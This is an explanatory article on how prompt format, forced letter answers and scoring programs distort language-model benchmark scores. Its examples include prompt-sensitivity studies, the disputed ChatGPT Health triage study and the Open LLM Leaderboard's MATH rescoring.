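The larger models' scores varied far less with prompt wording, although the spread on individual tasks still reached 8 to 10 points. DeepSeek V3 scored higher than GPT-4.1 but varied more, so the more accurate model was not always the more stable one.

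Work from 2026 supports this. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* compared 50 open models and found lower sensitivity in larger models, in models with supervised fine-tuning, and with few-shot prompts. *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, by Xie, Liang and colleagues, analysed 132,000 prompt variants and found that higher average performance went with lower variance. Part of that relationship is probably arithmetic, since a score close to 100% has little room to vary. GPT-4.1 is several generations behind the strongest models of late 2026, so its 3.2 points may well overstate how much format affects their scores.

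Seleznyov and colleagues also compared ways of reducing the sensitivity of the small models. Batch calibration measures how strongly a model favours each answer across a batch of questions and subtracts that preference. It lowered the spread significantly on six of the eight models and raised average accuracy on all of them. However, it assumes that the answers are fairly evenly distributed, and its performance dropped the most of any method when 90% of the examples had the same correct answer. Averaging the model's probabilities over several formats lowered the spread on four models but reduced accuracy, because one very poor format could lower the average. Extra training on examples in many formats raised accuracy a lot but reduced the spread on only one model.

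### Do the answers change, or only the marks?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (*Flaw or Artifact?*, 2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from scoring. If the correct answer is "B", dogs, a program that looks for the letter may miss "I would go with dogs". Another common method, likelihood scoring, compares the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted answers and ignores what it would write. If the model would have begun its answer with "The correct option is", those probabilities may reveal little about which option it would have named.

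Researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers scored the answers with the usual programs and then with a language-model judge, which decided whether each reply matched the answer key.

The biggest change was for Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. With likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 28 points. With the judge, its average accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable across templates. The average correlation between rankings rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time.

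On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the ordinary scoring program recognised different ways of writing the same expression, and its rankings were about as stable as the judge's, so a judge isn't always necessary. Hua and colleagues also tested an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat. With the judge, the standard deviation of its accuracy fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, and its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. Its apparent sensitivity to prompt wording was therefore also largely a scoring problem.

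One of the most extreme examples in the FormatSpread paper comes from a task that involved classifying passages by type of stereotype. The two prompt formats differed only in whether a colon followed the labels "passage" and "answer". With likelihood scoring, removing the colons raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. When the program instead checked the text that the model wrote, accuracy was 61% with colons and 33% without, so which format did better depended on the scoring method.

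Still, scoring can't explain all of the variation. Habba and colleagues matched each reply to the option closest to it in meaning, which is more forgiving than looking for an exact string, and they still found large differences. Seleznyov and colleagues found likelihood scoring steadier than exact matching on all eight of their small models. This may be because their prompts contained two solved examples, which show the model what an answer should look like, while the multiple-choice templates of Hua and colleagues contained none.

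Individual answers also varied in the experiment by Hua and colleagues. Three students marked the replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under every template, ranging from 88% on the factual questions of SimpleQA to 52% on the hard science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Some of the differences in verdict may come from the marking, since the students had to mark ambiguous replies as wrong. But an average score can stay almost constant while individual answers change, as long as about as many change from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

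### Why the best and worst prompts mislead

The spread depends on how many formats the tester tries, because each new format is another chance of an unusually high or low score. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The expected gap between the best and worst is then:

| Formats tried | Expected gap in standard deviations | Expected gap in points |
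|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 6.2 |
| 50 | 4.50 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 10.0 |
| 500 | 6.07 | 12.1 |

The model is equally sensitive in every row. The measurements by Seleznyov and colleagues fit this rule closely. Llama 3.1 8B had a standard deviation of 5.2 points, which predicts a gap of 16.0 points over ten formats, and the measured gap was 16.1. For GPT-4.1, the predicted gap is 3.1 points and the measured gap is 3.2. Because the expected gap grows with the number of formats tried, while the standard deviation does not, spreads from studies that tried different numbers of formats are not comparable. Going from 10 formats to 320 would nearly double the expected gap, so the difference between Llama 2 70B's 17.1 points and the 7.5-point median is less alarming than it looks.

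Chance in the choice of questions adds to the gap. Imagine ten prompts that are equally good, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and a separate random sample of 100 questions for each. The standard deviation of a measured score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

or 5 points. The highest of ten normally distributed scores lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 8 points here. The winning prompt would appear to score 58%, and the worst about 42%, though there is nothing to choose between them. With 1,000 questions the winner's false advantage shrinks to about 2.4 points.

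Testers usually run every prompt on the same questions. An easy set of questions then raises all the scores together, which makes the differences between prompts smaller. If the scores have a correlation of 0.75, the expected advantage of the top-scoring prompt halves to about 4 points. The advantage disappears only if the prompts produce identical results.

If someone tries many prompts and reports the best score as the model's capability, that score combines a real improvement with luck, and only the improvement will carry over to new questions. Testers can remove the luck by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. Habba and colleagues found a related problem when they simulated the search for a good prompt. Picking the prompt with the best observed score worked less well than choosing the best numbering, separator, order and wording one at a time,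 because each of those choices draws on results from many prompts. Picking the top prompt became reliable only after tens of millions of answers.

### Estimating the whole distribution

Reporting how scores are distributed across prompts avoids relying on only the highest and lowest, but testing 100 templates normally requires 100 full runs. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presented PromptEval, a method that needs less computation. It adapts a statistical method from school exams, where examiners compare pupils who answered different questions by estimating how hard each question was. PromptEval compares templates in the same way.

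In its simplest version, PromptEval gives each template $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and each question $j$ a difficulty $\beta_j$. The probability of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(\theta_i - \beta_j))}$$

A template of strength 1 has a 73% chance of a correct answer on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. The tester runs a small selection of template and question pairs, balanced so that each template and each question appears about equally often. PromptEval finds the strengths and difficulties that best fit the results, then uses the formula to predict the results for the remaining pairs. Other versions also use features of the templates, such as whether they contain a colon, so that results from one template help predict results from similar ones.

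On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the method accurately estimated the distribution of scores across 100 templates using only as many model answers as two ordinary runs. The model therefore answered only about 2% of the questions with each template. Estimating the ends of the distribution takes more data than estimating the middle. The method also depends on the formula reasonably describing how templates and questions interact.

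Polo and colleagues suggest reading the distribution of scores across prompts at three points. The median describes typical performance, the 95th percentile is what an expert at writing prompts might achieve, and the 5th percentile is what an inexperienced user might get. A developer and a critic could fairly quote different scores from the same evaluation if each stated the percentile.

They also ran 100 templates on MMLU with 15 open models. Within a single subject, most models had a gap of around 10 points between their best and worst template. Some of this gap is due to chance, because a subject has only about 250 questions on average. Across all 57 subjects combined, the gaps were small, and Llama 3 70B Instruct ranked first with every template. Prompt format is therefore a much bigger concern for a claim about one subject, such as "this model is weak at law", than for a broad average.

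Models used as judges are also sensitive to prompt wording. When Polo and colleagues varied the prompt given to a GPT-4o-mini judge, the ranking of four similar models changed in 36% of the templates. The judge was rating the quality of open-ended replies, which is a less strictly defined task than comparing an answer with a key. Hua and colleagues got nearly identical results from two judges on ARC-Challenge, but they did not vary the judge's prompt in that comparison.

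### Faulty test or real weakness?

If the model's answer stays the same and only its score changes, the fault is in the test. A tester can easily check for this by saving the replies and rescoring them by hand or with a more lenient program. The 28-point standard deviation for Gemma 2 would have been much smaller after rescoring.

If the answer itself changes, whether the failure is spurious depends on who will write the prompts. A company that sends every request through one template can choose a format that works and test that one, which Sclar and colleagues accept as sound practice. The model's performance with other formats is irrelevant to that company, and a benchmark that used a bad format would underrate the product. Members of the public, however, write their own prompts, and their capitalization and punctuation vary. If a model answers a medical question correctly in one ordinary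 phrasing and incorrectly in another, patients will encounter that failure, so a test that reports it is valid.

METR's criterion for a spurious failure is that the same fix works on nearly all other tasks. Choosing a better format is hard to qualify as such a fix, since only Gemma 7B IT, among the 15 models on MMLU, showed a notable tendency to do best with the same templates across subjects. A more general fix is to ask each question in several formats and take the most common answer. Seleznyov and colleagues found that this cut the average spread from 3.2 points to 1.8 for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, without lowering accuracy. It takes several times as many model calls, which is usually practical in testing but may not be in a busy product.

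Varying the prompt can also strengthen the evidence that a model lacks a capability. If a model misses all 6,552 of DOVE's versions of a question, an unlucky separator or wording can't plausibly explain the failure, though the answer key may still be wrong.

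## Can a required answer format make a right answer look wrong?

A test can also make a correct answer look wrong by restricting its form. Many tests accept only a single letter, a fixed phrase or a set of machine-readable fields. In early 2026, critics publicly disputed a study reporting that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product for consumers, underestimated about half of medical emergencies. The researchers had required it to answer with a letter from A to D, and critics blamed that requirement for the result.

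### How a correct answer gets lost

A forced choice leaves no room for conditional advice. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, gave three small open models 60 vignettes (short written patient cases) and asked how urgently each patient needed care. A meant staying at home and watching the symptoms, B an appointment in the next few weeks, C an appointment within 24 to 48 hours, and D the emergency department. When Gemma 3 12B could answer in its own words, four of its replies gave advice that no single letter can express, such as emergency care if the blood pressure is above 180/120, a same-day clinic if it is between 140 and 180, and a review within two weeks otherwise. A doctor judged three of the four clinically appropriate. Gemma lost no marks for these replies, because the judges who had to turn them into letters chose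 an accepted letter each time, but the letters left out the conditions.

A model may also favour a particular letter or position in the list of options. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found this bias in many of the 20 models they tested. They traced it mainly to the models giving some letters a higher probability regardless of the options' content. A preference for A can lower a model's score when the correct answer is D, or inflate it when the correct answer is A.

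Shuffling the options reveals a preference for a letter, because a model that has one will keep choosing that letter whatever it stands for. Four recommendations can go with four letters in 24 ways, and Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues tested the 23 that differed from the original. Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B kept choosing the same letter no more often than chance, but they kept choosing the same recommendation in 64% to 83% of cases. So these newer models had no simple letter bias, although the experiment doesn't settle whether the largest ones do.

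The original order still hurt the smallest model. Gemma 3 4B scored 55.0% in that order, 69.8% averaged over the shuffled orders and 71.7% in free text. In nearly all the cases it got right only in free text, it had picked B when the correct answer was C. A tester who ran only the original order would have attributed the low score to poor medical judgement.

Other losses depend on how the harness reads the model's probabilities. Likelihood scoring goes wrong when the model spreads its probability over several wordings of the same answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. Suppose a test asks where a patient with a suspected stroke should go, and the model's probabilities are:

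| Wording | Probability |
|---|---|
| emergency department | 0.25 |
| ER | 0.22 |
| A&E | 0.13 |
| family doctor | 0.30 |
| anything else | 0.10 |

The model gives the emergency department a total probability of 0.60. But if the two listed options are "emergency department", at 0.25, and "family doctor", at 0.30, the harness compares only those two numbers and records the wrong answer.

Holtzman and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each option's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt that leaves out the question:

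$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{question})}{P(y \mid \text{neutral prompt})}$$

If the neutral probabilities are 0.05 for "emergency department" and 0.10 for "family doctor", the scores are 5 and 3, so the right option scores higher. The correction works when a wording takes about the same share of its meaning's probability with and without the question, because that share then cancels out. It improved the scores of GPT-2 and GPT-3 on a range of multiple-choice tests.

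Another remedy is to list the options in the prompt, which shifts probability towards the listed wordings. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues found that raising this probability does not always improve accuracy (*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, 2023). For recent models, the problem remains wherever a harness still ranks strings by probability. Testers can avoid it by letting the model write an answer and accepting "ER" as correct.

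First-token scoring is a shortcut for lettered options. The harness looks at the probabilities for the first token of the reply, ignores everything except the letters and picks the likeliest. The letters' probabilities then become

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in \text{allowed}} p_j}$$

Suppose a model has a 0.70 probability of starting its reply with "Go" (as in "Go to the emergency department"), 0.12 of starting with "C" and 0.08 of starting with "D". If the harness compares only the letters, C gets 0.60 and D gets 0.40, so it records C, even though the model would most likely have written advice that means D.

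Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the two readings in *"My Answer is C"* and found that the first token often disagreed with the answer that instruction-tuned models went on to write. The gap that Hua and colleagues measured between likelihood scoring and a judge has the same source. Reading the answer from the first token suits today's reasoning models even less, because they write out their working before they answer, so the first token isn't their answer.

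### The ChatGPT Health study

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in Nature Medicine, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how well ChatGPT Health triaged patients, or sorted them by urgency, within days of its launch in January 2026. They ran 60 vignettes under 16 conditions each, for 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced barriers to care, and whether the message included an anchoring statement, a remark that pushes towards false reassurance or alarm. They reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It also erred in the other direction, sending roughly 65% of non-urgent cases to a doctor, according to DHInsights (2026).

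Nature Medicine's *Peer Review File* (2026), which contains the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, shows that the emergency figure is based on only four clear emergencies among the 60 vignettes. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone with diabetes. Each illness was described once with test results and once without.

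| Emergency | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 (87.5%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 (15.6%) |
| Both | 64 | 33 (51.6%) |

A reviewer objected that 960 responses overstated the amount of testing, because most of the variations barely changed the model's answers. The 52% is close to the average of two cases, one that ChatGPT Health nearly always got wrong and one that it usually got right. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection), it answered correctly all 128 times.

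The same reviewer asked whether the researchers had tried other prompts, and suggested letting the model answer openly and then sorting its answers into the four levels. The researchers replied in the *Peer Review File* that they had tested only one template. They said they had required the model to answer with a letter because this makes results reproducible and leaves less to the marker's interpretation. They conceded that open conversation might produce more hedged advice, and added this to the paper's limitations.

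Their template required the model to use only the information in the message, write an explanation of up to 150 words, state its confidence, and pick a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. The explanations help show whether the letter misrepresented the model's advice. In the quoted replies it did not, because the explanations contained the same mistakes. For the asthma patient, ChatGPT Health called the raised carbon dioxide an early sign of poor ventilation, but argued that the findings didn't prove immediate respiratory failure and that the patient could still speak in full sentences. For the patient with ketoacidosis, it named the illness and still recommended outpatient care.

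OpenAI, which was defending its own product, objected to the ban on questions. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* quotes a post in which a member of OpenAI's health team described a re-run of the released cases with follow-up questions allowed. The model asked for more context in over 80% of the apparently concerning cases. That is a reasonable first move for a chatbot, but the quoted post doesn't give the advice that followed, and asking a patient with a failing airway for more details isn't the same as sending them to hospital.

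### The asthma experiment

The most detailed rebuttal is by Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), a group based at Macquarie University in Sydney. In the first version, in March 2026, they blamed "evaluation format, not model capability". When they added a second experiment, whose results pointed to the opposite conclusion, they narrowed the title and the conclusions. The current version is called *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*.

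The first experiment tested five models on 17 new cases that language models had written under a doctor's direction. In one condition, the model received instructions like those in the original template. In the other, it received only a message in a patient's style and replied freely, and two language models converted the reply into an answer letter. A cleaner comparison on the asthma case, with 25 attempts per cell, kept the medical content the same and changed only the required answer format.

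| Model | 17 cases, forced letter | 17 cases, free text | Asthma, forced letter | Asthma, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 64.1% | 68.2% | 4/25 | 25/25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.5% | 66.8% | 6/25 | 25/25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.4% | 71.8% | 0/25 | 25/25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.5% | 71.2% | 25/25 | 25/25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.8% | 72.4% | 25/25 | 25/25 |
| All five | 63.6% | 70.1% | | |

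The three low asthma scores are strong evidence that requiring a letter answer can hide a capability. The three models recommended emergency care every time when they answered in their own words, but rarely or never when they had to choose a letter. No other restriction, such as the ban on questions or the word limit, had a comparable effect when the group added the restrictions one at a time.

However, the effect was far from general. Both Claude models got the asthma case right every time in either format. Across all 17 cases, free-text answers scored only 6.4 points higher, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse with them. Even that gain can't be attributed to the letter requirement alone, because the forced-letter condition also included a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) and the free-text condition did not.

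The wording of the case also mattered. In the main comparison, the group wrote the asthma case in several styles. With a very short patient message and the full set of restrictions, all five models chose the emergency level in all five runs. With a longer, more realistic message and the same restrictions, they chose it in 12 of 25 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 chose it in none of its five. So the required letter answer could cause a model to fail when combined with one wording of the case but not with another.

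The experiment can't explain the original ketoacidosis errors. All five models recognised the group's ketoacidosis case every time in both conditions, but that patient had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting, with rapid breathing and fruity breath. The original patient was at an early stage and could keep down sips of water.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues also ran the original study's prompts unchanged, including the forced letter, on two of the models. They used all 16 variants without test results for each of the asthma and ketoacidosis cases. GPT-5.2, which had scored 4 out of 25 in their own forced-choice asthma test, recommended emergency care in all 16 variants of both cases. Claude Opus 4.6, which had seemed unaffected by the forced choice, did so in only 7 of the asthma variants and 9 of the ketoacidosis variants. Its ketoacidosis result depended almost entirely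 on the anchoring statement. It was right in all eight variants without the statement and in one of the eight with it. Every variant forced a letter answer, so that requirement can't explain why Claude got some variants right and others wrong.

They also removed the answer instructions from one variant of the asthma prompt. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care with the instructions but gave less urgent advice in all four runs without them. Four runs are weak evidence, but they count against the idea that the model does better when it can answer in free text.

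The group also did not test ChatGPT Health, which was not available in its region. A product adds its own instructions to a model, and perhaps other software, and any of these could have caused or prevented the errors.

### The original cases, with and without the letter

In their second experiment, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested six models on the original study's 60 vignettes, each in its basic variant. They rewrote each vignette in a patient's voice without adding or removing facts. A doctor checked every rewrite, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the urgency or the content.

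| Prompt and answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, with its required letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's voice, free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's voice, one letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

Here, requiring a letter answer gave better scores. The last two rows share the same patient message, so the message can't explain the difference between them. When the group kept the original wording and removed only the answer instructions, accuracy fell only slightly, from 81.4% to 80.6%.

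The 50% figure needs careful interpretation, because all of those misses were advice to see someone the same day, and the scale has no level for that. C means within 24 to 48 hours and D means the emergency department now, so the judges had to choose one, and they chose C. Also, 60% of the free-text answers to the emergency cases made going to hospital depend on something the patient was to check or report. In a conversation, the patient's next message would settle whether to go, but a judge in a single-message test has to mark the plan as it stands.

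The judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the models tested. They disagreed with each other on 11.5% of the free-text answers. In a deliberately difficult sample of 24, a doctor who couldn't see their labels initially agreed with at least one judge on 14 of 23 answers. The doctor was then asked only what the model had literally recommended in 15 disputed answers, and agreed with at least one judge on all 15. Most of the remaining disagreement was about what the right advice would have been, and the doctor's own choice fell within the accepted range on only 6 of the 15.

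The roughly three-point difference between free text and the original prompt is also uncertain. It was statistically significant with one judge's labels but narrowly missed significance with the other's, and the tests didn't account for the same cases recurring across models. The group acknowledges a more basic limit, that each format produced a new response. The design shows that scores depend on the format, but it can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the advice was marked.

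The experiment also doesn't provide a lower figure for ChatGPT Health. Its 17% comes from six other models on the basic variants, while the headline 52% pools 16 variants per vignette. ChatGPT Health missed one of the four basic variants, the asthma case with test results. Under the original prompt, the six other models' eight misses were all on a different vignette, the asthma case without test results.

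Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that their error rate was probably a lower bound, since real patients write less clearly than doctors. The rewrites don't support this where style is concerned, because models that had to give a letter did slightly better with the patient's voice. But the rewrites kept every fact, so they didn't test the effect of leaving facts out, as real patients do. Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a formal reply to the rebuttal.

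Instructions can matter more than whether a model answers with a letter or in prose. In an extra run on the same patient messages, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues told the models to act as an experienced clinician doing remote triage and to return one of four fixed labels. With these instructions, GPT-5.3 Instant rose from 74.2% in free text to 90.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 80.8% to 66.7%. These figures are rough because there was only one run per case.

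Adding a confidence rating did not recover the doubt that a letter answer hides in either of two tests. In the original study, ChatGPT Health's stated confidence did not predict whether it was right, after adjusting for how hard each vignette was. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used different cases and required an A to D label, a rationale and a confidence rating. The chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence in all 23.

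### Looking for the effect inside the models

The open models allow a more direct check on where the format takes effect. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal state whether a case was an emergency. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random emergency above a random non-emergency, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. While the models were reading the vignette, the probes scored between 0.95 and 1.00, whichever form of answer the prompt went on to require. Just before the answer, the scores were lower:

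| Model | Before a letter | Before free text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The researchers conclude that the format probably acts when the model selects an answer, not when it reads the vignette. The probes only modestly support this. These models read from left to right and the vignette comes first, so their internal state during the vignette can't depend on the instructions that follow. The signal also fades about as much before a free-text answer as before a letter, so the fading can't by itself explain why the two formats produce different answers. Probes can detect information that a model doesn't use, and when the researchers altered format-related parts of Gemma 3 4B's internal state, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed.

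The effect of free text varied as much among the three small models as among the large ones. It raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy by 17 points but lowered Gemma 3 12B's by 10 and Qwen3 8B's by 7, although the last difference could easily be chance. A tester therefore can't correct for forced choice by adding a fixed number of points to every score.

### When a list of options raises the score

Strict marking can also make correct free-text answers count as wrong. In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) tested models on 142 questions about current Australian medical rules, such as which medicines the state subsidises and when a child needs a vaccine. Each model answered every question twice, first from memory and then with the text of the relevant rule in the prompt. If a model got a question wrong both times, Epstein classed it as a reasoning failure, since having the rule had not helped.

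An early version had 168 reasoning failures in 3,042 pairs of answers. When Epstein read the items behind most of them, he found many correct answers that didn't match the key's exact wording or punctuation. The program required an exact match, so it rejected "the entire limb" where the key had "entire_limb", and a range written with a dash where the key had a hyphen. This resembles surface form competition, except that the loss happens in the marking. Epstein added an explicit list of options to nine more of these items and ran all 25 models on them again. Reasoning failures fell to 77 in 3,072 pairs. The nine items accounted for the whole drop, from 107 failures to 16, because he did not re-run the others.

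The drop of 91 is not a count of spurious failures, because recognising an answer in a list is easier than producing it, and a model can guess. Converting the items raised the chance of a correct blind guess from zero to between 1.3% and 25%. Epstein made guessing harder by taking many of the wrong options from answers that models had given, but he says his data can't separate the two effects. When models answered from memory, one item went from 0% to 96% correct after conversion. The models may have known the answer already and worded it differently, or recognised it only once they saw it.

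At least 25 of the 107 failures in his data come from wording alone, since a program that ignores differences in capitals, underscores, dashes and leading articles marks those answers correct without using the list of options. Most of the others differ from the key by a paraphrase. Someone who knows the rules could settle them by marking the saved free-text replies, which would measure the wording penalty without making the task easier.

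Some items were still difficult even with the options listed. One of the rules applies "unless there are exceptional circumstances", yet 13 of the 28 models in the latest version chose "no exception applies" when shown that rule. Wording can't explain that mistake, because the correct option was on the list.

### Does structured output lower reasoning scores?

Developers often need replies that other software can read, for instance in JSON, a notation made of named fields. They can request the format in the prompt or enforce it with constrained decoding, which at each step removes every token that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the rest. First-token scoring rescales the probabilities of the answer letters in the same way.

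In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues reported that format restrictions lowered scores on reasoning tasks, and that stricter formats generally lowered them more. On classification tasks, a strict format could help. Part of the drop in reasoning scores came from the order of the fields. On one reasoning task, GPT-3.5 Turbo filled in the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it answered before doing any work. For example, a model multiplying 37 by 24 can write down 740 and 148 and then add them if the reasoning comes first, but it must produce 888 in one step if the answer comes first.

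The company .txt, which makes software for structured output, replied in *Say What You Mean* (2024) that the structured prompts were worse because they gave less information about the task than the free-text ones. It repeated the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with matching prompts and a structure that allowed for reasoning, and the structured answers scored slightly higher on all three. The company had a commercial interest in that result and tested only one small model, but its criticism of the prompts is valid because the original comparison had changed the instructions along with the format.

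Later tests suggest that a required format's effect on accuracy depends on what it restricts. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) found that constrained decoding slightly improved accuracy, including on school mathematics problems. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) argued that a very restrictive format can prevent a model from working through a problem, and got better results by constraining only the final expression and not the working. These findings are compatible, since a format that leaves room for the working does little harm to accuracy. Many current models also reason before they begin the formatted reply, which should make the order of the fields less important.

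Current models rarely break the format. Epstein required JSON throughout AusClinBench, and only six of 7,952 results were missing because the program couldn't read the reply. Counting the unreadable answers as wrong would lower Claude Fable 5's score from 82.2% to 81.0% on the questions answered from memory. AusClinBench has no free-form condition, so its results can't show whether the JSON fields made the models reason worse. Two of the six unreadable replies came from Claude Sonnet 5.5, which both times wrote a complete JSON answer and then a second one correcting the first.

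## How does scoring misread what a model wrote?

A person marking Claude Sonnet 5.5's double reply would probably have accepted the second JSON answer as a correction of the first, but a scoring program only applies the rule its author wrote. Testers commonly use four marking methods, and each rejects some correct answers.

### Four ways to mark a reply

Exact matching, which lowered models' scores on AusClinBench, accepts only a reply identical to the key. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about what a desert environment is, in which option C is "arid and parched". If the key is "C", exact matching rejects the reply "C. arid and parched".

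Pattern-based extraction searches the reply for a fixed phrase, such as "The answer is" followed by a letter, and compares only the letter with the answer key. Programmers usually write these patterns as regular expressions, a compact notation for searching text. In the desert example, the model ended its reply with "The most probable answer may be C." None of the patterns matched, so the program found no answer.

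Symbolic checking, which is used for mathematics, converts the reply and the key into algebraic expressions and tests whether they are equal, so it accepts $7\sqrt{2} + 14$ when the key is $14 + 7\sqrt{2}$. Differences in notation can still cause errors. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists answers that the company's old checker got wrong, including "k = 1", which it failed to match with "1".

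Another language model can also grade the answers. It handles unexpected wording better, but irrelevant details can affect its grades. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained open models to reason in Greek and used a language model to judge their grammar. For one of the models, a bug put a stray marker in front of correct answers, which caused the judge to fail them, so the training seemed to have made that model's Greek worse. After the researchers fixed the bug, the judge passed 40 of the model's 58 answers, compared with 32 of 57 before the training.

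Molfese and colleagues measured how often extraction goes wrong. Four people read 1,000 replies from eight small models and recorded the answer each reply gave. The regular expressions matched these readings well when the prompt prescribed an answer format, and least well when it asked the model to reason first. Over the full set of 5,700 questions, the regular expressions found no answer in 0.6% of replies with a prescribed format, 5.5% of free-form replies and 8.2% of replies with reasoning. Some of those replies contained no valid answer, so the figures are upper limits on how often the regular expressions missed one.

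These misses changed a conclusion about the models. When regular expressions extracted the answers, average accuracy was 57.6% with reasoning and 57.7% with a prescribed format, suggesting that reasoning made no difference. With xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers, accuracy was 60.3% and 58.0%, so reasoning appeared to help. However, xFinder also agreed less with the human readers when replies contained reasoning. Some of those replies argue for C and then end with "Answer: A". The human readers treated such replies as having no valid answer, but an extractor that returns either letter may mark them correct by luck.

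### The last letter mentioned

Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran into a more damaging extraction error. Their prompts told the model to write "The answer is" and a letter on a new line, but their program scanned the whole reply and took the last option mentioned. If a model answers the desert question with "The answer is C", then adds that deserts get little rain, which rules out B and D, the program records D. The model would have received the mark if it had stopped after "The answer is C".

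The error therefore penalised models that explained their answers. On one set of questions, it gave a Greek-trained model a false advantage of 29.8 percentage points, which disappeared when the program read the requested line first. A significance test would not have caught the error, because the advantage was 18 times the expected random error. Such tests account for chance in the choice of questions, but a faulty scoring rule favours the same model however many questions the tester adds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who withdrew the result, work for the company that releases the Greek models, so the error had favoured their own product.

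A scoring program that looks for a particular line needs a rule for replies without one. One evaluation's program searches the rest of the text and reports how often it had to. For a Greek-trained version of OpenAI's Gpt-OSS-20B, the line was missing from 70% of replies. That version scored 74.6% on mathematics overall and 92.2% on the replies that contained the line. The gap may exaggerate the effect of the format, because the model may have left the line out more often on hard questions. Training largely corrected the omission in a Qwen model, where reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, cut the share of replies without the line from 24% to 2.5%.

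The same program also misread numbers. Greek uses a full stop to separate thousands, but the program read 114.200 (114,200 in English notation) as 114.2. As a result, it marked five correct answers out of 1,100 wrong for one model. It could also mark a wrong answer correct, because it turns 3,5, the Greek way of writing three and a half, into 35, which might match the key. Testing the program on English replies would not have revealed either problem.

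### Rescoring 3,751 models

Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used to run a public ranking of them called the Open LLM Leaderboard. One of its tests, MATH-Hard, contained 1,324 difficult problems. The prompt showed five solved examples, and a model had to end its answer with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The scoring program extracted whatever the model wrote in place of [ANSWER], converted it to a symbolic expression and compared it with the answer key.

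Correct answers failed at the extraction, conversion and comparison steps. A reply that ended "So it's 1/9" lacked the required sentence, so the program extracted nothing. When the answer was the equation $2x + 4y + z - 19 = 0$, the converter kept only the 0. The comparison step treated $7\sqrt{1/2}$ and $7\sqrt{0.5}$ as different numbers.

Hugging Face noticed the problem because Qwen models scored much lower than their developer had reported. It replaced the checker with Math-Verify and re-evaluated all 3,751 models on the leaderboard.

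| Models or subject | Change with Math-Verify |
|---|---|
| All models, average | +4.66 points (61 more problems solved) |
| Algebra problems, average | +8.27 points |
| Prealgebra problems, average | +6.93 points |
| Qwen models | scores more than doubled |
| DeepSeek models | scores almost tripled |

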